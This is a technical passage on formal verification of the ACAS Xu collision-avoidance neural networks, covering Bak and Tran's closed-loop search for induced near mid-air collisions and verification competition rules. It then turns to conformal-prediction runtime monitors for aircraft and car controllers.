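RTCA, which develops American avionics standards, accepted ACAS Xa as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have a standard for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, also lists ACAS sXu for small drones and gives air taxis as a second use for ACAS Xr.

Lee and colleagues expected ACAS Xa to be widely deployed soon after the 2018 decision, but it is unclear how many airliners carried it by late 2026. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, an undated thesis written after ACAS Xa was developed, describes TCAS II as the only collision avoidance system in use. The jet in the Washington collision of January 2025 had TCAS II.

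The ACAS Xu tables take up about 5 GB, compared with 300 MB for the 2012 prototype, and researchers have tried to replace them with much smaller neural networks.

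## ACAS Xu neural networks and collisions that random simulation seldom finds

Researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the ACAS Xu table, which lists when a drone should turn. The networks need about a thousandth of the table's storage and did about as well as the table in millions of simulated encounters. A Stanford group then proved that many of their individual outputs were sensible. But Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They usually needed less than a minute to find one that ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even with perfect sensors and another aircraft flying straight.

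### From 2 GB to under 3 MB

The table for turns has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of five advisories. One is "clear of conflict", which means the drone need not turn. The others are weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second, to the left or right.

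Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) why this was too much data. The full table was hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still had 120 million states and needed over 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers could not hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The group estimated that a version under 120 MB would fit.

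A neural network that approximates the stored scores can replace the table. The group's first network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB. It chose a different advisory from the table in 2.0% of states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of an NMAC was 0.0127% with the network and 0.0155% with the table. The network may have done better because its scores vary smoothly between the stored states, whereas the table uses the score of the nearest one.

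However, the network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders at once and consider several possible positions for each, so it needs hundreds of evaluations every second. The group therefore trained a separate network for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each of the 45 networks has only about 11,000 parameters. An evaluation uses one network and takes slightly less time than a table lookup.

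The first set of 45 networks had an NMAC probability 25% higher than the table's. One cause was a penalty in the table that made the scores jump, and networks approximate jumps poorly. After the group removed this penalty from the training data and made another correction, their probability was 0.0145%, compared with 0.0147% for the table.

High average agreement between a network and its lookup table can hide poor agreement in the states that require a turn, because most states require none. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the published networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. Compression may not explain all of the mismatch, because these tables have almost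 four times as many states as the table used to train the networks.

### Why a correct output every second is not enough

The networks became a standard test for verification tools after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used them to demonstrate a new method. Each network in the published set has 300 neurons. A neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If an engineer knew which neurons output zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and positive outputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

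Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive neurons. It uses a standard method for linear problems to search for an input that violates the property, and at first lets some neurons break the rule that negative sums become zero. It then repairs these neurons one at a time, and considers the active and inactive cases separately for a neuron only after several repairs have failed. If no violating input exists, the property is proved.

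The group tested ten properties. The third was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in about 11 minutes each.

This proof is open-loop because it concerns one output at one moment. Suppose the intruder is straight ahead and the network advises a weak left turn, then a weak right turn a second later, then a weak left turn again. Every output satisfies the property, but the drone keeps flying towards the intruder, with its heading only swinging back and forth by 1.5 degrees. Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop proof, which covers both the network's outputs and the motion they cause.

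Unlike the highway controller, the ACAS Xu networks had no separate proof covering the motion between decisions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an early attempt at closed-loop analysis, noted that nobody had proved the networks prevent every collision.

Open-loop tools have since become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex needed 110 hours to prove the first property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four more. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks in that year's competition, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. The rules allow six hours for the whole set, or under two minutes per check on average. But solving every check does not show whether a drone using the networks would avoid a collision.

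### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system would have to handle sensor errors, delays and an intruder that turns, so it should at least be safe when none of these occur.

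An encounter starts with the aircraft farther apart than the networks' range of 60,760 ft, about 10 nautical miles. It ends in a collision if they come within 500 ft horizontally when no vertical separation is left. The drone's speed can be from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder's can be up to 1,200 ft/s.

The search starts from the collisions. Only the relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always be at the centre of the map, flying east. Bak and Tran divided the collision states into cells 500 ft wide, with steps of 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Four cells cover the area around the intruder, and there are 11 ranges for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's and 240 for the drone's heading. Each cell also specifies one of five last advisories and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout or were losing vertical separation:

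4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 cells.

For each cell, the program calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. If the last advisory was a strong right turn, for example, the drone's heading was then 3 degrees further left. The program rounds the possible earlier states to a grid and runs the network on each one. It keeps the states where the network advises a strong right turn, because those could have led to the collision, and discards the rest.

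The program repeats this second by second. If it runs out of earlier states, no encounter can lead to that cell. If it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found a valid starting state that leads to a collision.

Because the inputs are rounded, the program only has to run the networks on a finite list of inputs, without analysing their neurons. But the result applies to this rounded version of the system, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter on the original networks with exact inputs. If the collision disappeared, they made the cells smaller and searched again. They proved that this eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded version is safe.

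### A drone turned back into danger

The first search, with the coarsest cells, usually found a collision within a minute, and the replays confirmed collisions in the original networks.

In the most worrying one, a drone flies at 114 ft/s, or 68 knots, while an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 ft apart if neither turned. But when they are about 54,500 ft apart, the network advises a weak right turn, and the system keeps advising right turns every second. Over the next 54 seconds, the drone turns almost 90 degrees and ends up 254 ft from the intruder.

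This is an induced NMAC, a danger that a good risk ratio can hide, as Bak and Tran point out.

In another encounter, the intruder flies at 390 ft/s and the drone at 111 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The probable cause is that the system records the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Both ends of this range represent an intruder directly behind the drone. If the intruder moves slightly to one side, the network's input jumps from −180 to 180, even though the situation is almost the same.

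A third drone starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but it flies at only 140 ft/s against the intruder's 1,113 ft/s, and the two still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the networks' range so that such a drone can turn earlier. They also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the drone free to manoeuvre.

### Speeds at which the proof succeeds

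Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast drones only. They limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, halved the cell size in position and speed, and checked about 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes. None led back to a legitimate start, so the rounded version is safe at those speeds under their assumptions.

The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Further searching found a borderline collision in the original system with the drone at 964 ft/s. The aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when they lost vertical separation, 1.5 ft inside the limit.

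The proved range has little practical value on its own, because 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe at much more ordinary speeds, 200 ft/s for a drone and 185 ft/s for an intruder. That proof took about a minute but covers only those exact speeds.

Neither proof applies to the original networks, which receive exact inputs. A drone could instead carry the rounded version, which would behave like a large table whose entries a small network calculates when needed. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier. However, rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse.

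The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 ft/s could cross the 1,000 ft danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time, but the published proofs don't rule out a collision between checks.

### What 1.5 million random runs would find

Bak and Tran then tested how well random simulation would find collisions. They used batches of 1.5 million runs, the same number as in the first evaluation of the compressed table, and kept the assumptions of their own search. Each run started just outside the networks' range, with random speeds and directions. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with a changing vertical separation.

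| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Runs per collision | about 88,000 | about 21 million |
| Chance that a batch finds no collision | almost zero | about 93% |
| Fastest drone in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a collision found backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The 93% follows from the average. If collisions occur independently at an average of 0.07 per batch, the chance that a batch contains none is e^(−0.07), or about 0.93. An average of 0.07 also means that the 100 batches produced seven collisions in total, so at least 93 of them had none. These collisions are rarer because the aircraft have to lose their vertical separation while they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

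An engineer who ran one such batch would therefore probably see no collisions in 1.5 million runs. The formula for failure-free tests would then give 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 500,000 ends in a collision. That would be correct, since the actual rate in these simulations was about one in 21 million, but the networks would still have the fault.

When the two aircraft are at the same altitude, random simulation finds collisions easily but misses the more extreme ones. The drone was usually the slower aircraft in these collisions, averaging 133 ft/s compared with the intruder's 998 ft/s. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses which aircraft was slower.

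The original evaluation had also recorded NMACs, in roughly one in 8,000 encounters. But its simulations included sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders, so some NMACs were expected, and the results did not show whether the networks caused them. Bak and Tran removed the sensor errors and manoeuvres, and showed that the system could cause collisions by itself.

These rates don't measure the risk of a real flight, because Bak and Tran made all speeds and directions equally likely, and most random starts never bring the aircraft close together. In the typical simulated collision, the intruder also flies at an unusual speed, about 590 knots. In the encounter where the direction jumps from −180 to 180, the speeds are more ordinary, at 66 knots for the drone and 231 knots for the intruder.

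### A prototype and the tables in use

The networks were an early prototype. According to Boniol and colleagues, the operational ACAS Xu uses certified tables, so the collisions are not evidence that the system in use is unsafe. They also do not show that compression caused the fault, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and the table that the networks imitate might lead to some of the same collisions.

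It is not obvious what the networks should be compared with. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against the ten properties from 2017 and found that four of the properties each failed on at least one table. Some of these checks covered more situations than the originals, but a network that satisfied all ten properties would have to disagree with the tables somewhere. Reluplex had also found violations of the second property in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that these were later judged acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour the previous advisory.

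There may also be less need for the networks now. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged. This reduced each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB for all five. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables in every stored state, but they leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

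Another approach keeps the networks and adds table entries for the states where they are wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these "safety nets" as combining a network's small size with a table's provable correctness. They need more storage, at least 65 MB per table by Boniol and colleagues' estimate. Both approaches preserve the table's decisions, so any collisions that the table allows would remain.

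### Closed-loop proofs since 2022

Closed-loop proofs exist for simpler collision avoidance networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses two open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Earlier researchers had proved that both systems keep aircraft apart. The HCAS proof allowed for sensor errors and pilot delay but covered only one fixed speed for each aircraft. It took 227 hours of processor time for networks with half as many neurons per layer as those for ACAS Xu.

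General-purpose tools have improved, but they still solve fewer closed-loop problems than open-loop ones. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, the tool from the emergency braking study, on 12 standard problems, none of which was ACAS Xu. The specification was true in eight, and CLIPPER proved it in all but two, which involved a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft. The group's proofs also cover only motion calculated in small time steps by Euler's method, as in the highway simulator.

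ACAS Xu is in some ways harder to verify than a system with one controller. The drone switches between networks during an encounter, and a full proof has to cover every direction and speed at which an intruder might approach.

### Rounding errors in the proofs

Even an open-loop proof can be wrong about the network that runs on the aircraft, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. A computer therefore gets 0 if it calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first.

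A neuron adds up dozens of numbers, and different computers may add them in a different order. This usually changes the result only slightly, but it can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues point out, so a correct proof about the network's formula may not hold when a particular computer runs the network.

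Verification tools also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these precautions do not guarantee a correct result.

The organisers of the verification competition changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits on the input, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input has to be exactly within the limits. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its answer to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They also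 test every counterexample with the same version of the same software. This makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases have no answer that holds for every computer.

Ordinary programming mistakes in the verification tools are a further risk. On the ACAS Xu checks, three of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect, though in some cases this may have been only because a valid counterexample was missing. The three tools with perfect scores agreed on all 139 proofs, so a mistake in any one tool is less likely to matter. An AI system wrote the code for one of these three, Vibecheck, from a person's instructions (known as "vibe coding"). Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers in the competition's main track.

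Bak and Tran's method is less vulnerable to rounding errors because it relies on running the networks instead of on reasoning about them. Its proofs still depend on the aircraft's computer giving the same outputs as the one used for the analysis. Its counterexamples are easier to trust because anyone can check them by replaying them. Most current tools offer no similar way to check a claim that a property holds, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of such claims.

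## Predicting during a run that it will become unsafe

In one of the encounters that Bak and Tran found, a drone turned towards an intruder for 54 seconds before the two nearly collided. A program monitoring the encounter would have had that time to detect the danger. In runtime verification, such a program, called a monitor, checks a run against the specification while the run is under way.

Lindemann and colleagues pointed out that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 can still have unsafe runs, so they designed two monitors that each forecast the rest of a run and bound the forecast's error. In simulations of a fighter aircraft and a car, a bound designed to hold in 95% of runs held in 92 to 98 of every 100. But when unsafe runs were rare, the 5% of runs in which the bound was allowed to fail could include all of them.

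### What the start of a run reveals

In the group's example with an offline probability of 0.5, runs that will succeed already look different by step 100 from runs that will fail. The group also shows a system whose runs are less regular and harder to forecast.

Some dangers are easier than others to predict from the start of a run. If a car fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road, a monitor that recognises those conditions can identify nearly every dangerous trip. But if every trip carries the same 1% risk, a monitor can't predict which ones will fail until something starts to go wrong.

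Rare failures are also harder to predict than common ones. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of the runs that will fail and 10% of those that will succeed. If half of all runs fail, a run with the sign has a 90% chance of failing. If only 1% of runs fail, the same sign raises the chance to about 8%, so most warnings are false alarms.

### A formula and its margin

A monitor needs the specification in a form that a computer can evaluate. Lindemann and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. One of their specifications for a car that has to keep to its lane is

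G[10, ∞) (|c| ≤ 2.25).

Here c is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, and G means "always". The brackets give the period, which starts 10 seconds into the run because the car may begin up to a metre off centre and needs time to settle.

STL also gives each run a robustness score, the margin by which the run satisfies the formula. For this formula, the score is the smallest value of 2.25 − |c| during the period. A car that strays at most 1.85 m scores 0.40 m. One that strays 2.40 m scores −0.15 m, and the negative score means it violated the specification. The score uses the smallest margin because "always" requires the condition to hold at every moment. For "eventually", written F, it uses the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold once.

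Engineers can combine these operators. For example, another of the group's specifications says that whenever the car is 1.25 m or more off centre, it must return to within 1.25 m of the centre in at most 5 seconds and then stay that close for another 5 seconds.

### From past errors to a verdict

In the group's direct method, engineers use some recorded runs to train a predictor, a neural network that forecasts the rest of a run from its first part. They keep another k runs for calibration. For each calibration run, they subtract the actual margin from the margin that the forecast implies. The result is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.

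They then sort these k overestimates from smallest to largest and take the one with rank

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the error probability they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value C. During a new run, the monitor forecasts the remaining steps and accepts the run as safe only if the predicted margin is greater than C.

Suppose there are only nine calibration runs and δ is 0.2. The overestimates, in centimetres, are

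−12, −7, −3, 0, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 30.

The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so C is 14 cm. If the forecast margin for a new run is 40 cm, the monitor accepts the run, and the true margin is probably at least 26 cm. If the forecast margin is 10 cm, the monitor does not accept the run, because an error of 14 cm would make it unsafe. The monitor is not predicting that the car will leave its lane, since the true margin could easily be positive.

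The method works because the new run comes from the same distribution as the nine old ones. Its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and in eight of them it is at most 14 cm. This argument is the core of conformal prediction, and it does not require a good predictor. A poor predictor produces a large C, so the monitor accepts few runs, but the bound holds just as often.

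A smaller δ requires more calibration runs. With nine runs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives rank 10 of nine, which doesn't exist, so the monitor can never accept a run. The minimum is 19 calibration runs for δ = 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999,999 for one in a million.

### Bounding each future state

The indirect method bounds the error in the forecast state, such as an aircraft's altitude, at each future step. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 750 m. The forecast for one second from now is 800 m, and the error bound for that step is 30 m. In the worst case the aircraft will be at 770 m, which leaves a margin of 20 m. The monitor repeats this for every step and accepts the run if every margin is positive.

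All these bounds have to hold at once, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Dividing δ makes the method more cautious than the direct one. But the method also shows which part of the specification the run may violate and when, which can help in choosing a response.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) later made the indirect method less conservative in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. They scale the errors at each step to a comparable size and rank the runs by their largest scaled error. One ranking then covers all the steps, so they don't need to divide δ among them.

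### An F-16 and a car in a long left turn

Lindemann and colleagues first tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter automatically manoeuvring to avoid the ground. The starting altitude, speed and angles varied at random. After 2.3 seconds, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. The group trained the predictor on 1,520 runs, used 5,680 for calibration and set δ to 0.05.

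The direct method's error bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and neither method accepted an unsafe run. Accepting no unsafe runs is weak evidence by itself, because a monitor that rejected every run would achieve the same result. The indirect method gave lower margins, as expected. With 5,680 calibration runs, its formula gives rank 5,680, so the bound at each step was the largest error in the calibration set.

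The group then tested the direct method on two neural networks that steer a car through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator. One had learned to imitate an expert controller, and the other used a control barrier function, a learned function that defines a safe region for the car to stay in. Each network had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The indirect method was impractical here because 200 calibration runs are enough for at most ten future steps.

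In an earlier offline study, *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran each of these controllers 1,000 times and counted how many runs met each specification. The table combines the two studies, using the offline figures for the versions that received the car's full state.

| Controller and requirement | Runs that met it, offline | Error bound held | Unsafe runs accepted |
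| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, stay within 2.25 m | 97.5% | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, stay within 2.25 m | 100% | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation, recover quickly | 70.3% | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, recover quickly | 97.4% | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The bound held in 380 of the 400 cases, exactly the intended 95%. The spread from 92 to 98 is unsurprising, because results from 100 test runs vary by chance and a bound calibrated on only 200 runs may hold in anywhere from about 92% to 98% of future runs. With 5,680 calibration runs, the true rate is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 95%.

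The monitor was most useful for the imitation controller's recovery requirement. The offline figure of 70.3% implies about 30 violations in 100 runs, and the monitor accepted only one of them. An offline certificate could have given this failure rate but could not have identified which runs would fail.

The result is much less impressive for the barrier function controller. The offline figure implies two or three failures to recover in 100 runs, and the monitor accepted two, so it may have missed most or all of them. The offline study found no violations in the second row, so there was probably nothing for the monitor to catch.

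### Rare failures and a 5% allowance

These misses are consistent with the guarantee. If 2.6% of runs are unsafe, a monitor that accepted every run would be wrong 2.6% of the time, within the permitted 5%. The guarantee is informative about rare failures only if δ is much smaller than the failure rate, and a small δ requires many calibration runs.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 occurred about once in 260,000 trips. To guarantee that a monitor would miss no more than a tenth of them, engineers would need a δ of one in 2.6 million and at least 2.6 million calibration trips. That is more than the 780,000 incident-free trips needed to demonstrate the incident rate before release. A monitor might miss far fewer incidents than its guarantee allows, but showing this would require other evidence.

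Engineers can instead bound the share of unsafe runs that a monitor misses. Lindemann and colleagues cite work by Luo and others that uses conformal prediction to do this. If the calibration set contains only unsafe runs, 19 of them are enough for a bound of 5%, but engineers have to record those failures first.

The 5% is also an average over all runs, not only the accepted ones. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs and accepts 200. The bound fails in about 50 of the 1,000, and all 50 might be among the 200 accepted, so up to a quarter of the accepted runs could be unsafe. The failures are likely to be somewhat concentrated among accepted runs, because overestimating a run's margin makes the monitor more likely to accept it. The overall failure rate is also normally not much below 5%. According to the 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues, such a bound normally holds with a probability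 of at most 1 − δ + 1/(k + 1), or about 95.5% with 200 calibration runs, which means it fails in at least about 4.5% of runs.

A prediction method can be reliable on average but less reliable on some roads. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, predicted how far a car with damaged steering or drive motors would stray from its planned path. They simulated 33,300 manoeuvres on road shapes measured in Braunschweig and aimed for bounds that held 90% of the time. Overall, the bounds held in 90.8% of tests. They held in 94.3% on the straighter roads but only 84.8% on roads with bends of less than about 330 m radius, where they failed nearly three times as often.

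The researchers corrected this by calibrating separately for the two kinds of road, which gave 90.5% and 90.8%. The correction is simple and effective, but it works only for differences someone has thought to examine. They tried several statistical measures for choosing the groups and settled on curvature after repeated training.

A real monitor also has to infer the car's situation from its sensors, whereas the CARLA monitor received the exact position from the simulator. In the 2022 offline study, a barrier function controller that estimated its position from a dashboard camera stayed within 2.25 m in 37.7% of runs, compared with 100% for the version with exact information.

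Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, used data closer to real traffic. They converted 8.8-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into small overhead images. Two monitors had to determine from these images whether safety conditions had held over the last few tenths of a second. They used 1,066 recordings for calibration and 567 for testing.

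The bounds held more than 90% of the time for every specification, as intended. For one condition, which the cars met at 96% of moments, the less cautious monitor certified 85% of moments as safe, including 31.9% of the unsafe ones. Because unsafe moments were rare, these mistakes made up only about 1.3% of all moments. The more cautious monitor certified 71.9% of all moments, including 10.4% of the unsafe ones.

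This guarantee covers only one randomly chosen moment in each recording, but a driver needs the monitor to be right throughout a trip. If a monitor with a 5% error probability makes 20 checks, the chance of at least one error could approach 100%, depending on how the errors overlap. Hoxha and colleagues therefore also calibrated their monitors on the worst error in each recording, so that the bound holds at every moment in 90% of recordings. These monitors certified no unsafe moment as safe, but they were much less useful. They certified only 46% to 52% of moments for the same condition and almost none for a combination of three conditions, although 34% of moments met all three.

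### When use differs from calibration

The ranking argument fails if new runs come from a different distribution than the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to such cases if engineers know an upper limit on how different the distributions are. One suitable measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

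If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability δ − ε during calibration has probability at most δ in use. Engineers can therefore calibrate for δ − ε instead of δ. With 200 calibration runs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the monitor uses the 195th smallest overestimate instead of the 191st. If ε is as large as δ, no finite bound is possible and the monitor can't accept any run.

This limit is easy to reach. If the car that fails on wet roads in low sun moves to a city where those conditions occur on 5% of trips instead of 1%, the distance is at least 0.04, so a guarantee with δ = 0.01 is impossible. For the racing car, covering the reflective surfaces raised the share of safe runs from 60% to 91%, so the distance between the two hallways was at least about 0.31, which rules out any δ below that.

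Zhao and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with δ = 0.2. In an F-16 example, they increased the typical random altitude noise from 3 ft to 3.5 ft and set ε to 0.142. With the direct method, only the corrected version reached the intended 80%. In another example, a robot arm had to pick up a box. They moved the box's starting area by 1 cm in two directions and estimated the resulting shift at 0.051. With δ = 0.05, even this small change would have ruled out a guarantee. They estimated the shift from hundreds of runs in the new conditions, data that engineers seldom have before deployment.

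Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use a small set of runs from deployment to give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble them. If wet roads in low sun are five times as common in deployment as in the calibration data, each calibration run in those conditions counts about five times as much. Weighting doesn't help if the calibration data contain no runs in those conditions. For example, recordings from a hallway without reflections can't be used to predict how a controller responds to reflections.

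A system can also monitor the assumptions behind an offline proof. Lindemann and colleagues cite work by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and others on such monitors. The delivery robot could measure each obstacle's speed and slow down if one moved faster than its proof assumed. This would have dealt with the mismatch in that example, provided the robot measured the speed early enough.

Some assumptions are much harder to check. On the racing car, a monitor would need a map or earlier scans to tell a reflected ray from open space. An assumption can also fail so often that checking it makes the system useless, as with one of the highway shields.

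In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) calculate the probability of staying safe from every state of a model before deployment and store the results in a table. During a run, their monitor looks up the states the system might be in and averages their safety probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is. If there is an 80% chance that the system is in a state with a safety probability of 0.99 and a 20% chance that it is in one with 0.60, the result is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912. They proved that these estimates do not overstate safety if the model is cautious and the probabilities of the states are accurate. They tested the monitor on simulated water tanks.

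*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a tool that checks requirements such as keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.99. It generates many possible true signals from each sensor reading and counts how many meet the requirement. By the formula they use, estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 simulated signals. A fast computer can generate that many, but they all come from a model of the sensor's noise, so generating more does not correct the estimate if the model leaves out a fault such as a reflected ray.

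### Whether a safe response remains

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. The car in the emergency braking example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor that predicts one second ahead warns of a stationary obstacle only when it is 20 m away, which is too close for the car to stop in time. A monitor that predicts two seconds ahead warns at 40 m, which leaves enough room.

Lindemann and colleagues applied their monitors to finished runs, as did Hoxha and colleagues. Neither group tested whether a driver or a backup controller could have prevented the violations. Acting on a warning can also cause a distribution shift, so a predictor trained on runs without interventions may forecast badly once a backup controller takes over. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) connects a monitor to an override that takes over when the worst-case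 margin becomes negative. Such an override still needs a manoeuvre that can restore safety from that point.

The car can instead check each manoeuvre before starting it. In the study by Reuter and colleagues, a car with badly damaged steering has to change lanes around an obstacle, with about 0.75 m of free space on each side. For a lane change with a maximum sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the predicted upper bound on the deviation is 0.56 m, so the car may go ahead. At 4.5 m/s² the bound is 0.87 m, and the car rejects the manoeuvre. If it rejects every option, it stops in its lane.

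Reachability analysis can make this check much stricter. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model suggests driving actions. The system checks the suggestions in turn, computing the positions that the car and other road users could reach if everyone else moves legally, and stops at the first one it can verify as safe. At the same time, it computes a fallback manoeuvre that takes the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely.

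Suppose the car has a verified fallback while it searches for its next manoeuvre. If it finds one that is safe and has a fallback of its own, it continues. If it doesn't find one in time, it carries out the fallback it already has. By the same reasoning as for the highway controller's stopping condition, the car always has a safe fallback, however long the trip.

This is a stronger guarantee than a 95% bound, but it still depends on a model. The set of legal movements doesn't include a driver running a red light, and the calculation leaves out any pedestrian the sensors miss. The computation also has to finish within a fraction of a second. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes full set calculations as too slow for real-time use in complex traffic, and faster methods as losing some accuracy. Reuter and colleagues report that one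 common type of reachability analysis is often impractical during driving for systems with more than five state variables, and their own car needs a model with ten.

The fallback has to be safe as well. Stopping may be reasonable on a quiet city street, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the closest equivalent for ACAS X is the condition Jeannin and colleagues proved for "safeable" advice, which requires that one later advisory can still prevent a near mid-air collision.
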